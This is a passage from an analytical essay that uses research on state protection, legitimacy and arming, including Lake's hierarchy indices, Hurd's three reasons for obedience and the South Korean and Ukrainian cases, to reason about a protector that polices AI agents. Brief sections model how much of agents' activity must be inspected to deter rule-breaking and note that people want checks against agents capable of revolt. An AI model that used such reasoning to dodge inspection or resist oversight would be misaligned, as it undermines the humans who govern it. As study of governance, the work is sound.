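Total arming may not fall, because the protector needs arms too. If it collects 72 units from each agent and spends them all on weapons, those weapons replace the ones the agents give up. Each agent's own 18 units plus the protector's 72 make 90 units of arms per agent, the same as under anarchy. If the aim is to reduce the total power held by AI systems, and the protector is itself an AI system, people would have to count its arms too.

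### Rulers who turn predatory

The levy must also be worth more to the protector than robbing its subordinates. Bates, Greif and Singh (2002), in *Organizing Violence*, study this problem with a model of a society without a state. Two groups divide their time between work, military training and leisure. They can keep the peace without weapons if both are patient enough, but the temptation to raid grows as they become richer, so they may have to either stay too poor to be worth robbing or arm themselves to prosper.

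A third party, whom Bates and colleagues call a specialist in violence, offers a way out of this choice. She does no productive work and lives on either taxes or what she seizes. If she protects property and the groups pay her, everyone can be better off. If she robs them, they stop paying, arm themselves and work less, so she has to live off people who are poorer and harder to rob.

A simplified version of her decision shows when the arrangement holds. Let *T* be her yearly revenue from levies, *L* what she could seize by robbing everyone once, and *W* what she could take in each later year. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to next year's income compared with this year's. She does better by keeping the bargain if

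$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge L + \frac{\delta W}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T \ge (1-\delta)L + \delta W$$

In the example of the ten protected agents, who produce 820 units in total, suppose the protector could take 50 units a year after a breakdown. If δ = 0.9, the protector needs at least 127 units a year to stay honest, or 12.7 from each agent. If δ = 0.5, it needs 43.5 from each. If δ = 0.1, it needs 74.3 from each, but each agent would give up at most 72, so no levy can satisfy both sides.

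A very low levy makes robbery more attractive, even though an agent might want the lowest levy it can get. Bates and colleagues also find a reason, apart from revolt, why taxes must not be too high. In their model, punishing someone who refuses to pay ends the peaceful arrangement. A ruler with a very large income would have too much to lose by doing this, so her subjects might not believe her threats.

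The formula also shows what might turn a reliable protector into a predator. A ruler who expects to lose power soon cares less about future revenue. Better weapons let her seize more. Rising prosperity has the same effect if her revenue does not rise with it, which could be a danger among AI agents whose output grows quickly while the levies on them stay fixed.

Bates and colleagues find this pattern in Liberia in the 1980s. The value of the country's exports fell, and the United States withheld subsidies after Liberia stopped letting it deploy forces there. The government printed money to pay its bills, so soldiers' wages lost much of their value. Ordinary soldiers began to harass citizens, and officers extorted bribes from foreign firms. People then stopped paying taxes and arranged their own protection, and public order collapsed. The case fits the model well, but it can't show how often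 a fall in revenue has this effect.

Medieval England shows that subjects can rebel when a ruler asks for too much. Its great landowners willingly helped pay for royal government while it provided order, but they rebelled when Richard I and John wanted more money for crusades and foreign wars. Magna Carta limited the Crown's power to tax and gave the rebels four castles as a pledge that the Crown would comply.

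The castles were useful because the barons still had arms of their own. In the model of Bates and colleagues, too, the ruler behaves well partly because her subjects can go back to defending themselves. A perfect protector (*s* = 1) would reduce its subordinates' arms to zero and remove this restraint. *The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández and Mazzuca, 2015) describes the same difficulty in the rise of the modern state, when European rulers who gained a monopoly of violence found it harder to promise credibly that they would respect private rights. Scholars usually credit checks and balances with solving the problem. These checks would matter even more for AI agents, since people have good reason not to want agents capable of revolt.

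### Why a protector might bind itself

A protector can have selfish reasons to accept limits on its own power. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) studies what leading states do after winning major wars. The winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept. To build that order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It can do so by joining institutions that restrict how it uses its power and make it harder for it to leave.

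Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do to the losers. The losers can accept defeat because they don't risk losing everything. In return for its restraint, the leading state gets rules that suit it and may well outlast its advantage.

In the arming model, a protector could gain by restraining itself. If agents think it has only an even chance of keeping its promises, it can charge them at most 36. Suppose it accepts outside inspection and a permanent cap of 50 on the levy, and this raises their confidence to 0.9. They would now pay up to 64.8, so the protector can collect the full 50 and still leave them better off than before. Each agent's arms also fall from 54 to about 25. But the cap has to be hard to remove, because agents would have little reason to trust a protector that could abolish it overnight.

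Ikenberry finds that leading states relied more and more on institutions after 1815, 1919 and 1945, with mixed success. In 1815, undemocratic governments struggled to make commitments that others could trust, and Tsar Alexander of Russia's erratic personal diplomacy added to the problem. In 1919, an agreement was within reach, but Woodrow Wilson's stubborn convictions and missed opportunities helped to ruin it. After 1945, the United States had much more bargaining power, and it helped create the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods financial institutions. Its open political system also let allies see how it made decisions and gave them chances to influence those decisions.

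Fear of the Soviet Union also held the Western allies together, so this was not a clean test of the theory. Ikenberry therefore gives particular weight to the 1990s, when the alliance survived the end of the Soviet threat. Some realists attribute this instead to the United States being too strong for anyone to balance against. The Cato Institute has published a broader objection, that the picture of an orderly liberal world after 1945 leaves out the violence and coercion that were also part of American diplomacy. Self-restraint probably made American leadership easier for allies to accept, but we can't tell from these cases how much of their cooperation it explains.

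### Fear, self-interest and a sense of duty

Hurd distinguishes three reasons for obedience: fear, self-interest and legitimacy. Fear and self-interest involve much the same calculation, but people who obey because they are coerced end up worse off than before, while those who obey out of self-interest end up better off than under any available alternative. An agent that pays a levy of 20 and keeps 62 units is better off than it was under anarchy, but it will stay only while this is its best option. It would leave to raid its neighbours as soon as raiding would leave it with more. Hurd concludes that an order held together mainly by self-interest is fragile, because its members keep recalculating whether to remain.

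Legitimacy gives an agent a reason to obey that does not depend on what it gains each time. Suppose an agent can gain 10 units by breaking a rule, and the protector takes 50 units from it if it is caught. A purely calculating agent compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. It obeys only if that chance is at least

$$\frac{10}{50} = 20\%$$

Now suppose the agent also feels a duty to obey, and that breaking the rule would be as unwelcome to it as losing 6 units. The temptation shrinks to 4 units, and the protector needs to catch only

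$$\frac{10 - 6}{50} = 8\%$$

of violations. If every inspection reveals any violation, a protector that watches over 1,000 actions has to inspect 80 of them instead of 200. With a sense of duty worth 10 units or more, it would not have to inspect any.

A detection rate of 8 per cent would also be enough if the protector raised the penalty to 125 units. But an agent that has only 82 units can't lose 125, and a severe punishment for an honest mistake might drive agents away. Harsh enforcement may also lead to more rule-breaking, since Hurd notes that coercion tends to create resentment and makes people less likely to comply voluntarily in future. If resentment made breaking the rule worth 5 units more, the detection rate needed with a 50-unit penalty would rise to 15/50, or 30 per cent.

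Treating duty as one more consideration to weigh against the benefits of disobeying simplifies what Hurd means by legitimacy. In his account, people who accept a rule internalise it, which changes what they want. A driver who has internalised the rule against drink-driving leaves his car behind without weighing the fine against the convenience of driving home. The chance of being caught hardly matters to him, and that kind of calculation applies better to someone who is only half convinced.

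Hurd says that legitimacy takes more resources than coercion in the short run and fewer in the long run. A protector might have to hold elections, explain its decisions and hear appeals for a long time before it could safely cut back on inspections. Legitimate authority can also begin with force, since many governments that people now accept, perhaps including all modern liberal democracies, first ruled by coercion.

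The sum includes only the acceptance of the agents who obey, not that of the people affected by what the agents do, so a criminal group whose members felt loyal to its leader would be just as easy to run. A low need for inspection is therefore no evidence that an authority serves the public. It may not even show that the agents accept the authority, because agents that find obedience profitable also need little inspection. Hurd suggests looking at further signs, such as whether rule-breakers try to excuse themselves and whether others defend an institution when it is in trouble, but he admits that none of these is conclusive.

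### Elected and randomly chosen monitors in Uganda

Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested whether people cooperate more under an authority they have chosen themselves. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), they had 1,543 farmers from 50 Ugandan producer cooperatives play a version of the public goods game. In such a game, each player receives some money, decides how much to give to a common fund, and keeps the rest. The experimenters usually double the fund and share it among all the players.

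Suppose ten players have 10 coins each. If they all give everything, each gets 20 coins back. But one player's 10 coins become 20 in the fund, which is split equally among all ten, so that player gets back only 2 of them. Giving therefore costs the player 8 coins whatever the others do, and a selfish player gives nothing and hopes the others are more generous.

Baldassarri and Grossman gave one member of each group of farmers the power to punish the others. Some groups elected this monitor, and others had one chosen at random. Groups that elected their monitor contributed more, which suggests that fear of punishment was not all that mattered.

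According to Baldwin and Mvukiyehe's *Elections and Collective Action* (2015), Grossman and Baldassarri found that the effect of elections did not depend on any change in the quality of the leaders. This is evidence against the explanation that the election simply picked better monitors. It makes it more likely that choosing the monitor affected how the farmers behaved towards whoever held the position, as Hurd's account of legitimacy would predict.

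*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) analyses data on 1,541 farmers from 50 communities. It finds that authorities with the power to punish raised cooperation even when they were not elected, though the size of the increase depended on how they came to power. Washington Monthly overstates the result when it says that leaders need to be elected to induce cooperation. The magazine also reports that farmers cooperated more in their real organisations when they considered the leaders more legitimate. This suggests that the result is not limited to the experimental game, though members may also think better of their leaders because an organisation already works well.

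The experiment is only indirect evidence for the exchange of obedience for protection. The farmers contributed to a fund and had no weapons to give up, and the monitor did not defend them against anyone. The farmers also belonged to established cooperatives, unlike strangers meeting in an online market. Baldwin and Mvukiyehe add that a monitor chosen at random in an unfamiliar game has little legitimacy to start with, so an election looks good by comparison.

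Baldwin and Mvukiyehe's own study in Liberia found nearly the opposite. After the country's civil wars, some clan chiefs were chosen by small groups of powerful people and others were elected, while almost all chiefs who took office later were elected. The study used this change to compare 60 rural communities. People with elected chiefs gave less in a public goods game, took part in more protests and riots, and were not significantly more active in local or national government. The method of choosing a chief was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the communities may have contributed to these results. But a plausible explanation is that many people already regarded the customary method as legitimate, and elections were more divisive. Elections may therefore do harm where somebody already has an accepted claim to rule, but help where nobody does, as is likely in a new population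 of AI agents.

Other experiments also suggest that the source of an authority's power matters. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), groups failed to overcome free riding when each player punished individually. When players could voluntarily transfer their power to punish to someone else in the group, those who cooperated but did not want to punish gave it to members who would use it for the group's benefit, and cooperation lasted.

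Concentrating power without such consent seems to achieve less. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* examines groups with imperfect information about who has contributed. Having a single punisher ended the punishment of cooperative members but did not increase cooperation. According to *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a meta-analysis found that punishment by peers works better than punishment by a central authority, although an authority elected by the group does better than peers. A protector of AI agents would often have imperfect information too, since it can be hard to tell from a log whether an agent attacked another or made a mistake.

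How an authority is paid may matter just as much. *Punishment*, a research review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders could punish members of their groups. The punishments increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, and not when they profited from punishing. People presumably doubt that a fine is fair when the person imposing it keeps the money. A marketplace operator that kept the deposits it confiscated from misbehaving agents would give the agents' owners the same reason for doubt.

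## Whether protected states spend less on arms

In the arming model, agents hold fewer arms when a protector makes their output safe and they expect the protection to last. States are a good place to check this because their military budgets are on record and a few powerful states have protected many weaker ones. Lake made the best-known attempt in 2007, using data on US authority over other countries from 1950 to 2000.

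### How Lake measured American authority

Nobody can observe authority directly, so Lake inferred it from things he could count. He built one index for security and another for the economy, each with two parts.

One part of the security index is the number of American troops in a country per head of population. Troops give the United States some control over what the host does. By launching an attack from the host's territory, the United States can draw the host into a war, as happened to Saudi Arabia in 1991. The troops can also restrain the host. Lake points out that American soldiers near the Korean border protected the North from provocation by the South as well as the South from provocation by the North. He treats this control as authority if the host accepts the troops and plans its own defence around them.

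The other part measures whether the country could turn to allies other than the United States. Lake counts the country's outside allies, meaning those it does not share with the United States, adds one for the country itself, and divides 1 by the total. An American ally with no outside allies scores 1, one with a single outside ally scores 1/2, and one with three scores 1/4. A country not allied with the United States scores 0.

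Lake scales each part so that the highest value in 1995 equals 1, then adds the two and scales the sum the same way. Panama scored highest in 1995, so one unit of security hierarchy is the amount Panama had that year. Nearly all countries in the Americas and Western Europe had the highest alliance score, so one of them with no American troops would score about 0.5 on the whole index.

The economic index combines currency and trade. A country scores higher the more tightly it ties its currency to the dollar, on a scale from letting it float freely to adopting the dollar. It also scores higher if its trade with the United States, as a share of its GDP, exceeds its trade with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. Canada had the highest score in 1995.

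Lake then used linear regression to see how defence spending as a share of GDP varied with the two indices. Countries with more security hierarchy spent significantly less, but he found no such relationship for economic hierarchy. He suggested that he might have measured economic hierarchy badly, or that economic dependence on the United States does not guarantee protection. The second explanation would fit his theory well, since a country that gets no protection has no reason to spend less on defence, but he offered it after seeing the result.

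### How large the difference is

Miles Williams repeated the analysis in *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online teaching notes, using Lake's data but a different statistical model. He changed the model because linear regression works poorly when a few countries spend a very large share of GDP on defence and some spend nothing. His model accounts for whether a country was in a military dispute that year, its number of other allies, its GDP per person, its level of democracy and its military capabilities.

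The coefficient for security hierarchy was −1.46, with a standard error of 0.50. The model works with the logarithm of expected spending, so the percentage change for one full unit is

$$e^{-1.46} - 1 \approx -0.77$$

A country with a full unit would therefore spend about 77 per cent less than a similar country with none, though given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 91 per cent. The coefficient for economic hierarchy was 0.12, with a standard error of 0.24, so the data are consistent with economic hierarchy having no effect.

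Suppose a country would spend 3 per cent of its GDP on defence if it were under no American authority. The estimate then implies the following:

| Security hierarchy | Defence spending (% of GDP) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.3–2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9–2.4 |
| 1 (Panama in 1995) | 0.7 | 0.3–1.9 |

Only Panama reached the bottom row in 1995, and Williams shows that high scores were rare throughout the period. Some countries scored between 2 and 3 in other years, which is possible because Lake fixed the scale to 1995. The estimate for a full unit therefore depends heavily on a few unusual countries, so 77 per cent would be a poor guess at what a typical country saves by having a protector.

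Williams also found that protected countries start fewer militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. This matters because a country that expects to be rescued might spend less on arms and still pick more fights. One more unit of security hierarchy cut the odds of starting a dispute in a given year by about 62 per cent. In his model, a country with very little security hierarchy has up to an 8 per cent chance of starting one, and a country that scores between 2 and 3 has less than a 1 per cent chance. Economic hierarchy again had no clear effect. Williams warns that the analysis needs more checks. The lowest probabilities also come from the rarest scores, as before.

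### Why some alliances lower spending and others do not

An alliance can offer protection without giving anyone the right to command, so research on alliances helps show what protection does by itself. For decades, some scholars found that allies spend less on arms, while others found that they spend more.

DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, argued that a defence pact's effect on military spending depends on whether the ally is a democracy. States should find it safer to rely on a democratic ally, because a leader who wants to abandon the pact may face angry voters and may also have to overturn a treaty that the legislature has made law. Using 5,889 country-year observations from 1950 to 2001, they found that defence pacts overall made no detectable difference to military spending. But states with a democratic ally spent about 5 per cent less than otherwise similar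 states, and states with a non-democratic ally spent about 3 per cent more.

A difference of 5 per cent in one year can become much larger, because military budgets change slowly and each year's budget starts from the last. In their model, a proportion of 0.903 of any change in the logarithm of spending carries over to the next year. If the alliance lasts, the yearly effect of −0.0525 builds up towards

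$$\frac{-0.0525}{1 - 0.903} \approx -0.54$$

which means spending about 42 per cent lower. DiGiuseppe and Poast's own simulation puts the difference at 39 per cent after twenty years. This is a projection, though, and it is sensitive to the carry-over. When they allowed for lasting differences between countries, the yearly effect was −0.047 and the carry-over was 0.77. The same sum then gives an eventual reduction of only about 19 per cent.

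Even a democratic ally's promise of protection may not be enough to reduce a state's military spending. In *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) studied countries' alliances with the United States between 1960 and 2010. They combined visible signs of American support, including troops, joint exercises, arms transfers, leaders' visits and public statements, into one measure. An alliance without these signs had a negligible effect on military spending. Where the signs were strong (at the 90th percentile), an alliance reduced spending by about 0.9 per cent of GDP. The result was almost identical when NATO members were excluded.

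This figure compares American allies with countries that received equally strong support but had no defence pact. Among allies, DiGiuseppe and Shea estimate that those with strong support spent about as much as those with weak support, or slightly more. The most likely reason is that the United States gives the most support to countries in danger, which also have the most reason to arm. DiGiuseppe and Shea found a similar gap among the rivals of American allies, so visible support may deter attackers as well as reassure the ally.

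South Korea's reaction to a change in American policy fits the argument that protected states spend less on arms. In June 2018, President Trump announced an end to joint exercises with South Korea, although the alliance remained in force. By 2019, South Korea had said it would build an aircraft carrier and raise military spending by 10 per cent, citing an uncertain security environment.

The content of the treaty seems to matter too. Alley (2021), in *Alliance Participation, Treaty Depth, and Military Spending*, found that junior members of deep alliances, which commit members to extensive cooperation on defence, usually reduced their military spending, whereas junior members of shallow alliances often increased it.

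Together, these studies suggest that states arm less when they have good reason to believe that help will come, and that a written promise may not be reason enough. Agents in the arming model also keep more arms when they doubt their protector.

One result fits this pattern badly. DiGiuseppe and Poast also scored how closely allies coordinate their forces in peacetime, from 0 for a state with no defence pact to 3 for one whose pact provides for shared bases or joint troop placements. Each step up was associated with about 2.5 per cent more spending. A state that joins a democratic alliance with shared bases gets the reduction of 5 per cent but also moves up three steps, so it would spend about 2 per cent more overall. Shared bases ought to make protection more credible, so they should reduce spending. Perhaps the states that coordinate most are in the greatest danger, or their partners insist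 on a larger contribution.

### Whether protection causes the lower spending

Countries don't acquire protectors at random, so protected states may differ from others in ways besides protection. In particular, many of them might have been safe anyway. American authority is concentrated in the Americas and Western Europe, and when Lake added a separate term for each region, the estimates for hierarchy were typically no longer statistically significant.

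He argues that this doesn't refute his finding. Neighbours under the same protector have less to fear from one another, so part of the benefit of protection is shared across the region, and controlling for region removes that part from the estimate. He gives the example of Argentina and Brazil, which built rules for managing their rivalry under American protection, while India and Pakistan had no such protector and failed to build them. This is plausible, but it means the data can't be used to separate the effect of protection from that of anything else a region's countries share, such as an ocean between them and the nearest great power.

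Selection can also make protection look less effective than it is. A protector may station its troops where an attack is most likely, and the countries there will spend a lot on arms however well protected they are. Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of these problems. According to DiGiuseppe and Poast, 53 per cent of states that formed a defence pact with a democracy were spending a smaller share of GDP on the military five years later. The figure was 35 per cent for states that formed a pact with a non-democracy and 34 per cent for states that formed no alliance. DiGiuseppe and Poast still found an effect of having a democratic ally after accounting for rivals' military spending, wars and how democratic a country's neighbours were.

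Causation might also run backwards, if countries that can't or won't pay for an army look for a protector. When DiGiuseppe and Poast estimated spending and alliances together, they found that states with lower military spending were more likely to have a democratic ally. Having such an ally still reduced spending, so the influence probably runs both ways. Their method assumes that past alliances affect present spending only through present alliances and the other factors in the model, which is hard to verify.

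Lake's measures cover only the United States, a rich democracy with an exceptionally large military, so it would be risky to generalise from them to other protectors, let alone to a company that polices a marketplace for AI agents. DiGiuseppe and Poast's results are somewhat reassuring about other democracies. When they included separate terms for allies of the United States and of the Soviet Union, the effect of having a democratic ally shrank from about 5 to about 3 per cent but remained significant.

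The Soviet Union's example suggests that hierarchy does not always reduce arming. It dominated the other members of the Warsaw Pact, but they spent about 7 per cent more on their militaries than the rest of the model would predict. DiGiuseppe and Poast suggest that Soviet coercion, or even direct control, may have influenced these members' budgets. A protector with a powerful rival may want its subordinates' armies on its side and can use its authority to make them arm. An institution that governed AI agents while competing with another such institution could have the same incentive.

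### Free-riding as a rival explanation

Even if protection does reduce arms spending, the reason might have nothing to do with accepted authority. Protected states might be free-riding, which means benefiting from a defense that others pay for. A small NATO member that expects the United States to defend Europe however little it spends can save money on its army without believing that Washington has any right to give it orders.

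Free-riding and accepted authority both predict low military spending, but they predict different responses when the protector asks for more. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* recounts that American leaders have complained about their allies' spending since the Eisenhower administration. If the allies accepted American authority over their defence policy, they should have obeyed, so their low spending would count as evidence against the theory. But in Lake's account, authority covers some actions and not others. An ally might accept that the United States can forbid it to join a rival bloc, but not that the United States can set the ally's military budget. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any refusal could concern something outside the protector's authority.

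The United States tried to prevent free-riding from the start. It insisted, Lake writes, on a clause in the North Atlantic Treaty that obliged members to help themselves as well as each other. NATO also held an annual review in which members that had missed their defence targets had to explain why publicly.

According to E-International Relations, allies' defence spending is mostly a result of bargaining. West Germany hosted about 250,000 American troops during the Cold War and was still one of NATO's highest spenders on defence. In the 1970s, the United States had much more success pressing South Korea to strengthen its defences than pressing Japan, although it had the same number of troops in each country and Japan's economy was 25 times larger. American threats to withdraw troops frightened West Germany and South Korea more than Japan, because the first two each had a hostile neighbour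 across a land border, while Japan was separated from its potential enemies by sea.

The United States has also had reasons to tolerate low spending by its allies. An ally that can defend itself needs its protector less and may act more independently. Protectors therefore sometimes let allies spend little in return for military bases, favourable trade agreements or a decision not to build nuclear weapons. This is an exchange of protection for concessions, much as Lake describes, but it doesn't require anyone to believe in the protector's right to rule. Fear and self-interest, two of the three reasons for obedience that Hurd distinguishes, would be enough.

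Free-riding is a weaker objection to the finding about credible protection, because a state can free-ride safely only if it trusts someone else to fight. DiGiuseppe and Poast note that there was little sign of free-riding in the Warsaw Pact, or in the Arab League before 1979, although each had one member far stronger than the others. The evidence from states is therefore stronger for the claim that reliable protection reduces arming than for the claim that legitimacy does. An institution for AI agents might persuade them to give up spare machines by restoring hijacked accounts quickly every time, whatever they thought of its right to rule. Military budgets are little help in judging whether the agents would also obey the institution when that was inconvenient.

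### Whether troops and alliances measure authority

Lake chose his indicators because they describe ties that the weaker state could in principle loosen. It could ask the protector's troops to leave, look for other allies, float its currency or find new trading partners. If it does none of these for years, Lake infers that it regards the protector's influence as legitimate.

Critics doubt that such counts can capture how authority between states works. In *Embedded authority* (2017), Paul MacDonald argues that it depends less on formal rules than on informal practices and subtle manipulation, and that the dominant state often works through intermediaries in the subordinate one. If so, the United States could have very different degrees of control over two countries that host the same number of its troops. MacDonald also cites an earlier book by Lake, which says that voluntary hierarchies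 may be almost too difficult for dominant states to negotiate, and which emphasizes coercion by technologically superior states in such cases. If coercion creates the ties, their persistence is weak evidence of consent.

Lake replies that his indicators are meant to capture legitimate authority rather than pure coercion, because the ties are more or less discretionary. But some ties are much more discretionary than others. By Lake's own account, American authority over West Germany began with a military occupation. The West Germans may well have come to accept it, but one could not tell when they did from the number of troops in the country.

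The alliance measure also misses some of the countries that rely most on American help. It counts only formal treaties, so Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel score zero, and Lake acknowledges that these scores are errors. Israel and Saudi Arabia spent heavily on defence during this period, so counting them as protected would probably weaken the main result, which links protection to low spending.

Beardsley et al., in *Hierarchy and the Provision of Order*, instead use trade to measure hierarchy. They identify communities of states from their trade and treat a community as more hierarchical when its members' shares of that trade are more unequal. This measure has the advantage of not being tied to the United States, but unequal trade need not involve any authority or protection.

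Using troops to measure authority has another problem. If the United States sends 10,000 soldiers to a frightened country, that country's score on Lake's index of security hierarchy rises at once, even if nobody there has changed their mind about America's right to lead. The country may well then spend less on arms. Under Lake's index, this would look like an effect of authority, although the soldiers could have reassured the country just as well without any authority.

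## When protected states stop relying on their protector

If states hold fewer arms because they have a protector, they should rearm when they stop believing it will protect them, and several have. What a state does next depends a good deal on how its protector failed.

### South Korea's secret bomb project

Early in 1970, the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee objected strongly, but a division left in 1971. The defence treaty remained in force, and most American soldiers stayed. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) explains that Park feared Washington might still abandon South Korea if its wider strategic interests required it.

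Park Chung Hee already had reason to doubt the United States. Hayes and Moon (2011) recount in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* that North Korean commandos raided his official residence in January 1968, and that North Korea seized an American ship three days later. The United States negotiated for a year to free the crew. In 1971, Nixon made his overture to China without consulting Seoul.

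Park began a large conventional rearmament programme and a secret nuclear project. Washington encouraged only the rearmament. In 1972, his government started talks with France about buying a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. By mid-1976, more than 250 people were working on missiles. About fifty had been working on warheads but had made little progress. An American official calculated that the French plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type.

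The United States responded with threats. Lodal and Elliott, in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, described a plan to tell Seoul it might lose a loan for its second American-built reactor. In one memo from the National Security Archive, officials put the credits at stake at $249 million. In another, they warned that the French plant could make it hard to maintain American support for the security relationship itself.

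Washington also needed help from other suppliers. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, show that Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, insisted that Seoul cancel the French deal. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted American missile technology and kept postponing his approval of the plant. South Korea held out for more than a year before cancelling the contract in January 1976. Park suspended the weapons project that December.

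The United States offered South Korea reassurance as well as threats. President Ford promised to keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in the country. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in a fight over a poplar tree that blocked the view at the border. The United States sent warships and flew daily practice bombing runs until its troops had cut the tree down. Hayes and Moon think that such displays of commitment were the main reason Park gave up the project, although its poor progress made that easier.

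Later events partly support the view that doubts about American protection drove South Korea's weapons work. In January 1977, President Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and another American division from South Korea. By September, South Korea had resumed work on its missiles, and its researchers were trying to keep a nuclear option open. But the CIA found no sign of work on a bomb in 1978, so the new doubts did not revive the whole nuclear weapons project. According to APLN's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, in 1982 the next government closed the institutes involved.

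Some historians believe Park used the project mainly as a bargaining chip. He told the *Washington Post* in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection, and Choi and Lee describe how his government delayed the cancellation while it negotiated for compensation. On this view, he was arming partly to get better protection. Agents could stockpile spare machines for the same reason. If a protector offered better terms to whichever agent was stockpiling most, many agents would soon start to stockpile.

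### What Ukraine received in Budapest

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its territory, which it agreed to eliminate. In return, it wanted the kind of guarantee that allies give each other. Euromaidan Press (2014) reports that none of the powers involved would give one. On 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom instead signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994) to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

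They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter, and not to coerce it economically. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless Ukraine and a nuclear power attacked them together. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council, where each of them has a veto. The signatories would consult if a question arose about any of these promises, but none committed to defending Ukraine.

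The wording may have made the promise look stronger than it was. The English title uses "assurances", but the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that normally mean "guarantees", and all three versions are equally valid. The obligations themselves are about the same in each language.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), estimates that Ukraine's military spending rose from 3.7 per cent of GDP in 2016 to 40 per cent in 2025, the highest share in the world. Most of this spending pays for the war, so it doesn't show how much Ukraine would have armed out of distrust alone. Other countries have given Ukraine a lot of help, including $52.2 billion for its state budget in 2025, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

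Ukraine never accepted American or British authority in exchange for defence, so this was a failure of protection more than of hierarchy. The terms were poor because one of the states that made the promises was also the most likely attacker, and because Ukraine gave up something it could not quickly replace before anyone had tested the promises. An agent with the same choice would do better to hand over its spare machines a few at a time, as the protector showed that it could restore hijacked accounts.

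### South America without a referee

South Korea and Ukraine feared an enemy outside the arrangement. Subordinates may also need protection from each other, which is closer to the situation of AI agents on a shared network.

Butt (2013), in *Anarchy and Hierarchy in International Relations*, studies what happened when South America lost such protection. Like Lake, he sees the relation between powerful and smaller states as an exchange. He compares what powerful states supply to what a government does for its citizens. One such service is keeping neighbouring states from fighting over their borders, which the United States did much less in South America during the 1930s.

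The region then had an unusually violent decade. Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Chaco, a dry and thinly populated plain, from 1932 to 1935. Colombia and Peru fought over the Amazon port of Leticia in 1932 and 1933, and Peru went to war with Ecuador in 1941. The territorial disputes were mostly decades old, so the countries did not need new grievances to start fighting.

The Great Depression reached the region at about the same time and could have made governments more willing to fight, so the wars may not all be due to lacking a protector to settle disputes. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests a danger that wouldn't show up in military budgets beforehand. A protector whose rulings keep its subordinates from fighting can seem unnecessary for years because they are at peace.

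### Eastern Europe under Soviet rule

The Soviet Union kept order among its subordinates for about forty years, largely by force. Wikisum's *Lake*, a set of student notes on a 1996 article by Lake, summarizes his explanation of why the Soviet Union chose force while the United States chose an alliance. The Soviet army already occupied Eastern Europe at the end of the Second World War, so controlling the region took little extra effort. Control was also useful, because most of the Soviet Union's new partners feared it more than they feared the West and could not be relied on. The United States would have had to turn on its own allies to control Western Europe in the same way.

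If protected states fear their protector more than anyone else, its protection from others doesn't relieve their main fear. They obey because they have to, and they look for a way out. When Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, Soviet troops overthrew its government. In 1989, the Soviet leadership made clear it would no longer use force to keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in power, and nearly all of them fell within months.

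By 2004, the former subordinates Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria had all joined NATO. They evidently objected to the Soviet Union as their protector rather than to having a protector. The case supports Hurd's view that coerced obedience lasts only as long as the coercion, though in Eastern Europe that was decades. An authority that ruled AI agents by force alone might also look stable for years.

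### Austria-Hungary in 1914

Effective protection can also fail by encouraging those it protects to take more risks. Economists call this moral hazard, and it arises when somebody else will bear part of any loss. For example, a driver with full insurance might park more carelessly.

Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia in 1914 is a much-discussed example involving allies. That July, after a Bosnian Serb murdered the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Germany promised to support its weaker ally in whatever it did about Serbia, even if Russia intervened. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque". Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum it expected to be rejected, and declared war on 28 July. A week later, most of Europe's great powers were at war. Austria-Hungary lost and broke apart in 1918.

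The German government contributed to its ally's recklessness by urging Austria-Hungary to act quickly. Austria-Hungary was also not fully a subordinate, because it had not accepted that Germany had any right to forbid a war. This may be part of the problem, since a protector without authority has to answer for quarrels it has no right to stop. In Lake's 1996 account, too, a partner becomes less likely to start a war as the relationship becomes more hierarchical. Williams found that countries under American authority start fewer disputes, which suggests that protection does not usually lead to such recklessness.

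Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that a weaker ally may fear that its protector will drag it into a war, as well as fearing that its protector will desert it. They find that in three crises between the United States and North Korea since the Cold War, South Korea tried to reduce tensions by offering the North inducements and seeking international support for negotiations.

### American allies in 2025 and 2026

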